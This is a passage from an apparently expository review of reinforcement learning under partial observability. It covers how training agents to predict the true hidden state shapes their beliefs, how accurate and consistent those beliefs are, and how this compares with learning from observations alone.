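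Believer learned a strong policy on all five tasks. On Sphinx and Cookie, the only other method that did better than guessing used a critic that was given both the true state and the history. On Escape Room, no other method reached the portal consistently.

Wang and colleagues then varied the penalty for asking. With no penalty, every method learned to ask. At a penalty of 0.2, Believer came close to the best possible return and the agent with the privileged critic made some progress. At 0.3, only Believer learned to ask, although asking still gave a return of 0.7, against 0.33 for guessing.

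A short calculation shows why the cost matters so much. Suppose that after asking, the agent opens the right box with probability q. Asking then earns q − c on average, where c is the cost, and guessing earns 1/3, so asking pays only if

q > 1/3 + c

An untrained agent ignores the answer, so its q is 1/3. If asking carries no penalty, any improvement in q makes it worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.2, asking becomes worthwhile only when the agent opens the right box 53% of the time, and with a penalty of 0.3, 63% of the time. Until then, training on the reward discourages asking. As the agent asks less often, it gets less practice at using the answer, and many agents stop asking altogether.

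Predicting the true state avoids this problem. Before the agent asks, the best prediction is 1/3 for each box, which gives a log loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. After the sphinx answers, the best prediction has a loss of zero. The answer therefore improves the state prediction at the very next step, whatever the agent does with it. The reward comes several steps later, and only if the agent remembers the answer and walks to the right box. Wang and colleagues add that the answer doesn't help to predict the next observation or reward before the agent opens a box.

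The belief loss does not reward the agent for asking, because it trains only the belief. But a random agent sometimes asks by accident, and those episodes are enough to teach the belief network what the answer means. When the policy starts to learn, its input already indicates the right box after every question, so it only has to learn to go to the indicated box. As a result, q rises quickly, and asking soon earns more reward than not asking.

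Unlike the agents it beat, Believer uses labels, learns in stages, and starts from recorded episodes, so Wang and colleagues removed parts of it one at a time. When the belief network had to predict the raw state instead of the learned code, the agent failed on Sphinx and learned much more slowly on Cookie. The raw state in Sphinx is an image of 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 numbers, and only a few depend on the reward's location. A network can predict almost the whole image without remembering which box holds the reward, so remembering barely lowers its loss.

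Leaving out the penalty on the code's information content hurt on both tasks. Letting the code repeat what the agent could already see hurt only on Sphinx, where an ideal code holds only the identity of the right box. In Cookie, the code has to hold a lot anyway, including the state of the button and which corridors the agent has recently checked.

### Harder tasks gain more, up to a point

The earlier experiments each used a handful of tasks, but two studies from 2026 varied the difficulty systematically. Allchin added a loss for predicting the state to the same agents that often failed to learn it from reward. Some of the hidden machines were counters, which read a string of ones and zeros as a binary number and accept it if it is divisible by k. For k = 2 only the last symbol matters, but for an odd k the agent has to keep a running remainder for the whole episode.

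The table shows each agent's success rate as a share of the best possible rate, averaged over five runs, and how much the state label added.

| k | Success with reward alone | Gain from the state label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

The label did not help where reward alone was enough, but it nearly doubled success on the hardest counter. Runs with reward alone varied widely for k ≥ 5, so the exact order of the middle rows means little. In these machines the history determines the state, so the gain comes from learning to compute and remember rather than to handle uncertainty.

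Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of problems, with 60 tasks in a 9 × 9 grid world and ten random seeds per task. The agent sees a 5 × 5 window in front of it and has to discover hidden rules, such as which objects combine to make a new one. It receives a single reward at the end if it has reached the goal. An extra output learns to predict a short text, taken mostly from the simulator's records, that covers the agent's position, the goal, the current subgoal, whether the last action helped, and what the agent is carrying.

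On the 15 easiest tasks, where the goal object is already on the grid, agents with and without the extra output did equally well. On the 15 medium tasks, where the agent has to make the object first, the extra output helped every time, often by a wide margin. On the 15 hard tasks, it helped on about 40%, and neither agent could solve the rest. Neither agent could solve any of the 15 hardest tasks, which require lining up two objects along the way.

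The choice of labels mattered. On two medium tasks that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, predicting only the position and the effect of the last action worked well, but predicting only the goal and subgoal did not help. A likely reason is that each task has one fixed goal, so the network can learn to output it without using the history. The agent's position on the grid changes constantly and often isn't visible in the window, so the agent has to keep track of it. The label for whether the last action helped comes from the agent's own estimates of future reward, so the experiment isn't a pure test of privileged state.

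### What access to the state saves in theory

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves how much the true state can reduce the samples (episodes of experience) and the computation needed for learning, treating the two separately. Its main results cover problems with finite numbers of states (S), actions (A) and observations (O), and episodes of H steps. An algorithm counts as efficient in samples or computation if the amount it needs is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of these numbers.

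Without any assumptions about the problem, learning in a POMDP can require an unmanageable number of episodes. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), access to the state removes that obstacle. Finding the best policy is still computationally intractable in general, even when the transition and observation functions are known exactly. Cai and colleagues therefore looked for types of problem in which both the number of episodes and the amount of computation are manageable.

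In one type of problem, the history always determines the state. This is called the deterministic filter condition, and Allchin's machines satisfy it. If the agent needs its last k observations and actions to work out where it is, then learning without access to the state can take a number of episodes that grows like Aᵏ, where A is the number of actions. For four actions and k = 10, that is about a million. With access to the state, both samples and computation are polynomial, even if k is unknown. The algorithm learns a decoder that takes the previous state, the last action and the new observation and returns the new state. Because training supplies the state at every step, the algorithm can learn each step separately and never has to try out whole sequences. At execution, the agent feeds each decoded state back into the decoder at the next step and applies a policy learned for the fully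 visible problem.

The other type allows real uncertainty but requires the observations to be informative. A problem is γ-observable if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

where O is the table of observation probabilities. On the right is the total difference between the two beliefs, and on the left is the total difference between the observations they predict. The condition means that beliefs that differ must predict observations that differ in proportion. In a tiger game with a growl at every step, two beliefs that differ by d in the probability of "left" differ by 0.85d − 0.15d = 0.7d in the predicted probability of a growl from the left, so γ is 0.7. If growls were right only 65% of the time, γ would be 0.3.

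When observations are informative, the agent can ignore the distant past. Cai and colleagues show that a policy that uses only the last L steps can be nearly optimal, with L proportional to 1/γ⁴ and to a logarithm of the problem's size. At γ = 0.3, this guarantee requires a memory about 30 times as long as at γ = 0.7.

For these problems, earlier algorithms without access to the state needed quasi-polynomial samples and computation, meaning that the exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem. With access to the state, a polynomial number of samples is enough, but the computation remains quasi-polynomial, and earlier work shows that this cannot be improved even for planning in a known model. *To Distill or Decide?* describes it as an open question whether polynomial samples are possible without the state, so the reduction in samples is relative to the best known algorithms.

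Access to the true state reduces how much the algorithm has to estimate. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but at each time step the transition table has only S × A × S entries and the observation table S × O. With access to the true state, the algorithm can fill in both tables by counting, and can use policies that depend on it to reach states it has rarely visited. It then computes beliefs from the tables.

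Policies that see the state do not bias these counts, because the tables describe what follows from a given state and action, regardless of why the policy chose the action. The same policies would bias a belief network trained directly on state labels, as the previous section explained. Counts would still be unreliable for states that are almost impossible to reach, so the algorithm leaves those states out and reassigns their probability to other states.

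Errors in the belief reduce the agent's return by at most about H² times the size of the error, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With H = 10 and at most one unit of reward per step, an average belief error of 0.001 could lower the return by roughly 0.1 out of a possible 10.

The theory assumes that training supplies the exact state, and it mostly covers problems small enough to represent with tables. It also estimates the belief by counting rather than with a neural network trained on a belief loss, so its bounds don't apply directly to agents like Believer. Cai and colleagues tested their algorithms on random problems with two or three states, where they did better than two standard methods that also use the state. The tests did not include an agent that learned without the state, so they don't measure how much the state speeds up learning.

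### When the gain is small or absent

State labels don't help when reward alone already teaches the agent what it needs to remember. This explains why they made no difference in Hallway, on the smallest counters and in the free version of Sphinx, and may also explain why Xiao's privileged targets made no difference at the noise levels used in training.

Labels also help less when little is hidden. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents in games against an opponent. Two relatively simple agents that had to predict facts about the opponent beat a baseline without such predictions when the opponent's state was hidden, but not when it was visible. A more elaborate agent, with a separate network for each prediction, beat the baseline in both cases. The researchers argue that an opponent's identity and strategy remain unknown even when its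 state is visible.

Irrelevant detail can cancel the gain, as it did when Believer had to predict raw images. Conversely, privileged information can speed up learning when it is cleaner than what the agent observes. Earlier work found that the Informed Dreamer agent learned faster when its world model predicted privileged information instead of the next observation. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Informed Dreamer's training objective cannot make good use of facts that the observation lacks, and suggests that the agent may have learned faster because the privileged information contained less irrelevant detail.

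The form of the state matters too. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Sygnowski and Michalewski, who gave an Atari-playing agent the console's memory as well as the screen. The memory fully describes the game's state, but adding it didn't help. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, since a byte of console memory has no consistent meaning from one game to the next. They argue that beliefs avoid this problem because a probability means the same thing in every task. The experiment used the memory as an input, not as a prediction target, so it is only indirect evidence about belief losses. A belief over the possible contents of the console's memory would also be far too large to write out, so a designer would still have to choose which parts of the memory to predict.

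Finally, some agents fail for reasons that have little to do with the state. In one of Allchin's tasks, the string of symbols had to end in 1000. A simple classifier could read the state from the reward-trained network far more accurately than by guessing, but the agent scored only 0.41 out of a possible 1. The agent had learned the state and still chose its symbols badly, so training on state labels would help little. The hardest tasks in Nasir and colleagues' grid world suggest a similar limit. The agent has to line up the two objects before it can make the goal object, but it receives no reward for lining them up. State labels can prepare a network to learn quickly from a reward, but the agent has to find the reward first.

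## Does it make the agent's beliefs more accurate and consistent?

Supervision with the true state makes beliefs more accurate when the agent learns them poorly from reward alone. It does less to make them consistent, and it does not ensure that the agent acts on them. Most experiments so far measured return, which is a poor guide to belief quality because an agent can earn a high return with a crude belief or fail to use a good one. Separate checks are needed for whether a belief is accurate, whether it is calibrated, whether its parts agree with one another, and whether it follows correctly from the previous belief.

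### Accuracy and calibration

The most direct measure of accuracy is the log loss on episodes the agent did not train on. Moreno and colleagues scored beliefs this way. The average log loss also depends on how uncertain the state is, so a loss of 0.5 could come from an excellent belief in an uncertain game or a poor one in an easy game. Telling these cases apart requires the exact belief, which researchers can usually compute only for small problems.

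An agent trained on reward alone has no belief head to score, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the true state from the agent's frozen memory. They can also estimate the mutual information, in bits, between the memory and the exact belief, as Lambrechts and colleagues did. Mutual information shows only that the information is present, so a network that stored 0.15 wherever the correct belief was 0.85, and 0.85 wherever it was 0.15, would score as well as one that stored the belief correctly.

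An agent's beliefs are calibrated if the states it gives a probability of 85% turn out to be true 85% of the time. Calibration means little without accuracy, since an agent that always answers 0.5 in the tiger game is perfectly calibrated but useless. Log loss rewards both accuracy and calibration, but only under the training conditions. In Xiao's experiment, privileged targets did not improve calibration when the observations were noisier than in training.

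### The drawer and the shelf

As in Numpad, predicting facts separately can assign probability to impossible combinations. Suppose an agent knows that a key is either in a drawer or on a shelf, with equal probability. One output assigns 50% to "in the drawer" and another assigns 50% to "on the shelf". Both probabilities are correct.

| Possible world | Two independent predictions | Two-part mixture |
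|---|---|---|
| Drawer only | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shelf only | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |

The independent predictions put half of their probability on impossible worlds, where the key is in both places or in neither. The mixture gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two complete hypotheses. In the first, the key is certainly in the drawer and not on the shelf, and in the second, it is certainly on the shelf and not in the drawer.

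The independent predictions and the mixture both give each fact a probability of 50%, so they score the same when each fact is scored separately. They differ in log loss on the whole state. The independent predictions give the true world a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39, while the mixture gives it 0.5, for a loss of 0.69.

Once the agent opens the drawer and finds it empty, only the shelf hypothesis remains in the mixture, so the probability of the shelf rises to 1. Under the independent predictions it stays at 0.5, because the drawer gives no information about the shelf.

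State labels alone do not make beliefs consistent. No training episode has the key in two places at once, but a belief that predicts each fact with a separate output cannot express that. *LAMB* (2026), a method for agents built on language models, therefore represents the belief as a mixture of weighted hypotheses and trains it to predict a set of simulator facts jointly. The facts are independent within each hypothesis, but they can be correlated in the overall belief because they share the same choice of hypothesis. A mixture with too few hypotheses still gives some probability to impossible worlds. For example, if the key could be in any of ten places, two hypotheses would have to cover several places each.

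### From one belief to the next

Bayes' rule also determines how far each observation should move a belief. In the tiger game, a growl from the left should raise the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the tiger is on the left by about 1.73, whatever the agent believed before. An agent can break this rule at any level of accuracy, and one that follows it can still be wrong if it started from a bad guess.

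Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether three open-weight language models follow Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in games with hidden information. They used probes to read each model's belief about, for example, which type of opponent it faced. After every round, they compared the change in the belief's log-odds with the change that Bayes' rule required. The correlation between the two, called the Bayesian coherence coefficient, fell below half its initial value by round 10 in a repeated two-action game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a hidden-identity game.

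Correlation doesn't reflect the size of belief updates, so an agent that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Sobotka and colleagues therefore also measured the slope. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope was close to 1 in early rounds and lower later, so the model increasingly underreacted to new evidence. Nobody had trained these models on the hidden states of the games, so the results show what a belief loss would have to improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable language models update more coherently.

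A belief loss scores each step separately. Exactly correct predictions would be consistent from one step to the next, but small errors may not be. The network's design also affects accuracy. When Allchin trained networks directly on the true state of the hidden machines, a recurrent network stayed perfectly accurate on sequences four times as long as those in training. A plain transformer tracking whether the number of ones was odd or even fell to 54%, about chance, although it could see the whole sequence.

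### What supervision has to beat

On some tasks, agents trained on reward alone already learn most of the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated that the best networks trained this way in their T-shaped maze held about 6.5 of the belief's 6.7 bits, so a belief loss could add almost nothing there.

The result also held in tasks where the agent was truly uncertain. In one version of the maze, the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, and the best policies held at least 4.5 bits of information in memory. In another task, an agent climbed a mountain, sensing only a noisy altitude and not knowing which way it faced. Its return rose sharply as the information in memory increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. Across all the networks, though, the correlation between information and return was about 0.6, so information only partly explains return.

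Two details make this baseline weaker. Lambrechts and colleagues used an exploration rule that pushed the agent down the maze's corridor, so it didn't have to find the reward on its own. They also found that the memory held less information about the belief when the agent acted more randomly than its trained policy. Training on reward had made the networks track the state best in the situations they usually met. Lambrechts and colleagues themselves proposed adding a loss that raises the mutual information between the memory and the belief whenever states are available in training.

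Allchin's counters allow a direct comparison between training with reward alone and adding the state label. The measure is a probe's margin, in percentage points, over the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. For the counter with k = 3, the margin was 36 points with reward alone and about the same with the label. For k = 11, it was 19 points with reward alone and about 61 with the label. Supervision therefore improved accuracy most where the state was hardest to track, and success rates showed the same pattern. These machines involve no uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't test calibration.

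### Learning the update rule itself

Avalos and colleagues train a belief network to reproduce Bayes' rule inside their learned model of the environment, instead of scoring whatever belief the network forms. The policy acts on this belief, but training the policy cannot alter the belief network.

Privileged state is necessary only for the model and for two extra terms in the theory that keep the belief close to the true state. The target covers one step at a time, so, unlike in a recurrent network, training does not have to send errors back through the whole history.

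The method comes with two guarantees. The first bounds the average difference between the return that the learned model predicts and the return the agent earns in the real environment. The bound is a weighted sum of the errors in the model and in the belief. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight on the belief error is

(1 + 0.99 × 100) / (1 − 0.99) = 10,000

A belief error of 0.001 could therefore shift the predicted return by 10 out of a possible 100. This possible shift grows with the square of the time horizon, as does the bound of Cai and colleagues.

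The second guarantee is that histories with similar beliefs have similar expected returns, so a policy can safely treat them alike. This guarantee is weak for rare histories because its bound contains an error term divided by the probability of each history. For two histories that each occur once in a thousand times, the term is multiplied by 2,000.

*Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future* (Lambrechts, 2023) presents a theorem that a memory is enough for acting well if the agent can update it step by step and use it to predict the reward and the next piece of privileged information. Lambrechts notes that the theorem covers only perfect predictors and gives no bound for nearly perfect ones.

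The training loss of Avalos and colleagues does not fully match their theory. Their guarantees use the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. Because that distance is hard to minimize, they minimize a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and the guarantees carry over only as the divergence approaches zero. This divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in the belief loss, so it penalizes overconfidence less. Suppose the correct belief is that the key is equally likely to be in the drawer or on the shelf, but the network puts all its probability on the drawer. Their loss is then only ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas a belief loss would become infinite the first time the key was on the shelf.

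In experiments by Avalos and colleagues, their agent was the only one of three that learned to recall the suit of a card shown eight steps earlier. The other two agents did not use the true state, so the state labels may account for part of this advantage. On a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, an ordinary recurrent agent learned faster than theirs, and the two ended up performing equally well. Avalos and colleagues also reported that the belief error fell during training, but they measured it against their learned model rather than the exact belief in the real environment.

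### When errors fade

The guarantees are about the error after a whole history, but training reduces the error of a single update. Whether many small errors add up depends on a property of the environment called filter stability. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) calls a filter, the rule for updating a belief, stable if two agents with different initial beliefs come to agree after the same actions and observations.

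In the tiger game, suppose one agent starts with the correct belief of 0.5 in "left" and another starts at 0.9. Once they have heard two more growls from the right than from the left, their beliefs in "left" are 0.03 and 0.22. At a difference of four growls, the beliefs are 0.001 and 0.009, so the bad start hardly matters. Only an agent that started at exactly 0 or 1 would never recover, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability.

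The same forgetting limits how much error faulty updates can accumulate. Suppose each update adds an error of 0.01 and the filter shrinks existing errors to 80% of their size at every step. The total error cannot exceed 0.01 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Without shrinking, it could reach 0.5 after 50 steps.

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that errors in the initial belief shrink exponentially on average when the problem is γ-observable, the condition from the previous section under which different beliefs predict different observations. Random changes in the state can also shrink these errors. If the tiger switched to a random door at every step, the agent's old belief about its location would be irrelevant. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) names such mixing as a source of stability, along with observations that several states can produce.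 Such observations can't be enough by themselves. If a key never moves and the observations are pure noise, two agents with different guesses about its location will keep them forever.

Stability also explains why a short memory can be enough. *To Distill or Decide?* defines an approximate belief that starts from a fixed guess some steps back. In a stable problem, this belief is close to the exact one.

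A wrong model of the environment adds error to the agent's beliefs at every step, so the error never disappears entirely. In simulations, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) found that the final belief error grew as the model became less accurate and as the filter became less stable.

Allchin's counters with an odd k are a clear case of instability. An agent that miscounts at step 3 is still wrong at the end, because nothing it observes can correct the count. Tasks in which a crucial fact appears only once, like the answer of the sphinx, have the same problem. Supervision at every step matters most in these tasks, because each update has to be right the first time.

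### Beliefs in a team

The correct belief is harder to work out when an agent has teammates, because their actions can also be evidence. In *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Pritz and Leung (2025) gave each agent in a team its own belief network. The agents first acted at random while the simulator recorded the true state, and each network learned to infer the state from its agent's history. The agents then learned to act without access to the state or to one another's observations.

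Pritz and Leung tested this on four grid worlds with three random seeds, against two recurrent methods that learned from reward alone. Their agents ended with higher returns in three of the worlds: one where the team had to find out from an oracle which of three treasures was real, one where it gathered treasures within a limited field of view, and one where it collected keys to unlock an exit. In the gathering task, their agents learned more slowly than the other two methods at first, perhaps because their belief had to cover every part of the map they could not see.

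All the methods failed on the fourth task, HoneyComb. Ten agents start in the middle of a field with six reward sites, and only two of them know which two sites give higher rewards. The others could find out by watching where the informed pair goes. But in the random episodes used for pre-training, the informed agents moved at random like the others, so the belief networks correctly learned that their movements gave no information about the sites. This was no longer true once the informed agents began to head for the better sites.

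The earlier rule that a belief network can learn from any policy's data does not apply here, because it requires that the policy cannot see the hidden state. Informed teammates can see it, both during training and afterwards, so the correct belief about the sites depends on how they currently behave. As their behavior changes, the networks would need new state labels while the agents learn to act, which Pritz and Leung wanted to avoid.

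They checked the beliefs themselves only by eye, and only in the oracle task. Before the agents consulted the oracle, the predicted positions of the real treasure were spread widely around a point near the average of the three locations, where there was no treasure. Afterwards, the predictions separated clearly into three groups that matched the true locations. This shows that the networks learned what the oracle's answer means. Neither this check nor the gains in return show whether the networks' probabilities were calibrated.

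### Does the agent act on the belief that people can read?

A readable belief is useful to someone inspecting an agent only if it helps predict or explain what the agent does, which depends partly on the agent's design. The policy of Avalos and colleagues receives the belief as input and has no other memory, so all its information about the past comes through the belief. The policies of Nguyen and colleagues and of Humplik and colleagues can also use features or memories that the belief prediction leaves out.

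Testing with a probe whether training improved an agent's beliefs requires an untrained network as a control. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers to predict symbols from a process with four hidden states, where the exact beliefs about the hidden state were known. A probe recovered these beliefs well from the trained transformers, but it did about equally well on an untrained one. Recent symbols largely determine the belief in this task, and even untrained layers pass them on to the probe.

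An agent that acts on its belief should take the same action after any two histories that lead to the same belief, and this can be tested without access to its network. In the tiger game, one growl from the left should have the same effect as two from the left and one from the right. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports that language models violate this rule when equivalent histories are worded differently, and proposes computing the belief outside the model and using the model only to choose the action.

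Another test compares the agent's choices with the best choices under its decoded belief. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated two-action games if they had played the best response to the belief a probe read from them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the same kind of shortfall as the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one under the decoded belief. In a grid world, this loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned in text, even though the decoded belief became less certain. The model could see the whole grid, so the study concerns how a model uses what it has read rather than how it infers what is hidden.

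The strongest test is to change the agent's belief and see whether its action changes as predicted. Researchers edit the network's memory along the direction that the probe links to another state, and compare the result with a random edit of the same size. In seven of Allchin's policies trained with the state label, the edit produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. In five policies trained on reward alone, for a different task, the edit produced it in 4% to 47% of cases, and in two of the five it did no better than a random edit. The state label seems to make the decoded state matter more to the policy, although the difference in tasks weakens the comparison.

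Edits have had less effect on language models without such training. Sobotka and colleagues' edits shifted the model's choices as expected in about 70% of trials of the two-action game, where chance is 50%. In poker, edits to one model did no better than chance. A failed edit is hard to interpret because the model may store the same information elsewhere.

A language model's stated beliefs can differ from what probes detect and from how it acts. In four out of five comparisons, Sobotka and colleagues' probes were more accurate than the models' own answers to the same question. Okcu and colleagues found three cases in which a model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that mismatches between stated beliefs and choices are much rarer in the most capable models.

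## How does it compare with learning from observations alone?

An agent can also learn a belief without state labels, by training to predict what it will observe next. If its predictions are accurate enough, the memory it uses to make them contains everything it needs to act well. In most direct comparisons, agents have learned more from state labels, because observations may reveal little about the hidden state or may not depend on it until much later. But learning from observations works on real-world data, where nobody knows the true state, and it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which facts make up the state.

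Researchers call this approach self-supervised learning, because the training targets come from the agent's own observations, actions and rewards. The main methods differ in what the network predicts.

### Predicting the next observation

In the simplest method, a recurrent network summarizes the history as before, but the head predicts the next observation instead of the true state. In the tiger game, if the correct belief in "left" is p, the next growl comes from the left with probability

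q = 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.7p

In the tiger problem, the probability that the next growl comes from the left is 0.745 after one growl from the left and 0.83 after two. The prediction head can get both right only if the memory differs between the two histories, so training the network to predict growls also trains it to count them.

The training signal is weaker, however, because a growl is a noisy sign of where the tiger is. Remembering one growl lowers the average log loss by 0.27 if the network predicts the tiger's location, but by only 0.13 if it predicts the next growl. If growls were right 65% of the time, the reductions would be 0.046 and 0.004.

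When the observations are images, the network can learn to predict the next frame by minimizing squared error. If several frames are possible, the best prediction is then a blend of them, for the same reason that a predicted position can end up inside a wall. World models such as the one in Dreamer, a widely used agent that practises inside its learned model, add a random variable so they can produce different futures. Much of Dreamer's training still goes to reconstructing images, including parts that don't matter to the task.

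### Telling the real future from a random one

Contrastive predictive coding avoids generating images. A classifier receives the agent's memory, its next few actions and one observation. The observation is either the one the agent really made some steps later or a random one from other data, and the classifier has to tell which. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible classifier gives odds of

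P(observation | history, actions) / P(observation)

that the observation is real. After one growl from the left in the tiger game, these odds are 0.745 / 0.5 = 1.49 for another growl from the left and 0.51 for one from the right. The classifier therefore needs the belief as much as a head that predicts the growl directly.

With a contrastive loss, the network learns only what helps it tell the real frame from the random alternatives. If the real frame shows a forest and most random frames show a desert, colour is enough to tell them apart, so the network need not learn where in the forest the agent is.

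### Predicting the next internal state

A third option is for the network to predict its own next internal state, which is much smaller than an image and can leave out irrelevant detail. However, a network can predict its internal state perfectly by never changing it, and *Delta-JEPA* (2026) notes that models trained only on this objective can end up doing so. Designers guard against this by adding another loss, such as reward prediction, or by using a stop-gradient on the target so that training cannot move the target towards the prediction.

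Partial observability adds the difficulty that there may be no single next state to predict. In the tiger game, for example, the agent's memory after the next growl depends on which side the growl comes from. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) makes this point more generally and uses a predictor that represents a distribution over hidden states instead of one point.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) applies self-prediction to transformers by training the model to predict its own later hidden states at each step, with a stop-gradient on the targets. According to the paper's theory, this loss is enough to make the hidden state converge to a belief state. Adding a second loss, which compares the next-word probabilities computed from the predicted and actual hidden states, improved the results further.

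### A state made of predictions

Predictive state representations go further and define the state as a set of predictions. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced them in 2001. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The state lists the predictions for a few chosen tests, and the agent can use these to compute the prediction for any other test. For a POMDP with n hidden states, n tests are always enough.

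The tiger game needs only one test besides a constant, namely "listen and hear a growl from the left", whose probability is q. The probability of hearing two growls from the left in a row is 0.85²p + 0.15²(1 − p), which simplifies to q − 0.1275. Dividing by q gives the new prediction after a growl from the left:

q′ = (q − 0.1275) / q

At the start q is 0.5, so one growl from the left raises it to 0.3725 / 0.5 = 0.745, as before. After a growl from the right, the update is q′ = 0.1275 / (1 − q), which returns q from 0.745 to 0.5. The agent tracks its belief without a variable for the tiger's location, using only quantities it can check by listening.

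These predictions don't include rewards. Suppose a button flips a hidden switch that doubles all later rewards but changes nothing the agent observes. The agent should remember how many times it has pressed the button, but no prediction about observations depends on that. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) cites a formal proof that the original representations are limited in predicting future rewards, and describes an extension that also predicts them.

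The designer can also choose the tests. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) trains a summary of the history to answer questions, and treats beliefs and predictive states as examples of summaries that are enough to work out an agent's future reward. In this view, a state label answers one such question, and only a simulator can supply that answer.

### Why predicting observations is enough in principle

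A summary of the history is sufficient for acting optimally if it meets two conditions:

- the agent can compute the new summary from the old one, its last action and the new observation;
- the summary and the next action determine the probabilities of the next reward and observation.

Lambrechts credits the result to Subramanian and colleagues (2022). The argument resembles the one for beliefs. Suppose two histories have the same summary, and the agent follows the same plan after both. The second condition means that the next reward and observation have the same probabilities in both cases. The first means that the summaries are still the same after any given observation. Repeating these steps shows that the entire future has the same probabilities, so every plan has the same value after both histories and the agent loses nothing by forgetting which one occurred.

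Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2023), in *Informed POMDP*, derive from this the version for privileged information that the previous section mentioned. It requires that the information, i′, includes everything in the next observation o′. A summary f(h) that predicts i′ then also predicts o′, because

p(r, o′ | f(h), a) = ∫ p(o′ | i′) p(r, i′ | f(h), a) di′

Here h is the history, a the action and r the reward. The privileged information is also at least as informative about the next state as the observation, so Lambrechts and colleagues expected agents that predict it to learn faster. The condition matters because a label that covers only some hidden facts and omits the observation isn't guaranteed to be as informative.

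In theory, then, perfect predictors of observations and rewards do as well as perfect predictors of the state, but the two differ in how hard they are to learn. In the T-shaped maze, with a cue at the start and a corridor of length 50, a network trained to predict the cue has a loss of about 0.69 nats at every step if it has forgotten the cue, or about 35 nats over the corridor. For a network that predicts only the next observation and reward, forgetting the cue adds no loss until the agent turns at the far end, where the reward depends on the cue. The added loss there is at most 0.69 nats, it occurs only once, and its gradient has to pass back through some 50 steps of the recurrent network to reach the cue.

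### Four agents on two tasks

Moreno and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches in 2018. They trained four agents with the same architecture on each of two tasks:

- one that learned from reward alone;
- one that also learned to predict observations;
- one that also learned to predict the true state;
- one that received the true state as an input, which shows what an agent could achieve if nothing were hidden.

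The first task was MiniPacman, a Pac-Man-like game on a 15 × 19 grid. The observation-predicting agent's model encoded the history as a series of hidden variables and learned to reconstruct the observations from them. The second task was Numpad, in which the rolling robot sees part of the tile sequence and the other digits are blank. A correct tile lights up and earns a reward of 1 the first time. A wrong tile turns off all the lights, and the robot has to repeat its earlier correct tiles for no further reward. In this task, the observation-predicting agent learned to predict which tiles would be lit at the next step.

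Predicting the state increased reward significantly compared with learning from reward alone, while predicting observations increased it modestly. The tasks may explain the difference. In Numpad, the hidden digits affect the lights only when the robot rolls onto a tile, so the network learns nothing about the sequence from most next-step predictions. The state label gives it the full sequence at every step.

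Moreno and colleagues also measured how good the agents' beliefs were, though only in MiniPacman. For each agent, they trained a new model to predict the full state from the agent's memory, then tested it on games it had not trained on. Predictions from the state-supervised agent's memory were significantly better than the others, and predictions from the observation-predicting agent's memory came second. In sample games, the state-supervised agent kept track of the ghosts outside its window and remembered which food it had eaten. Remembering food eaten in a far corner helps an agent predict its observations only if it goes back there.

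This test of belief quality favours the state-supervised agent, because the new model predicts the quantity that agent had trained on. The comparison also covers only one observation-based method per task, and Moreno and colleagues expected that better ones might narrow the gap. Later experiments show that state supervision isn't always an "upper bound" on what modelling without labels can achieve, as they had described it.

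### What agents remember without labels

In the same year, *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) examined what networks learn from observations alone. The researchers collected data from an agent that moved at random through 3D environments and trained networks with frame prediction, contrastive prediction, or a contrastive version that also received the agent's future actions. They then trained probes to read facts about the true state from each network's memory, using the state labels only for this measurement.

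The networks learned beliefs that included uncertainty. In one test, the agent started at random in one of two identical parallel hallways. Its memory was consistent with both hallways until the agent could see out of the exit, when the uncertainty vanished. In a simple grid world, the belief held in memory excluded positions that the agent's moves had made impossible, then narrowed to three neighbouring positions when a wall came into view.

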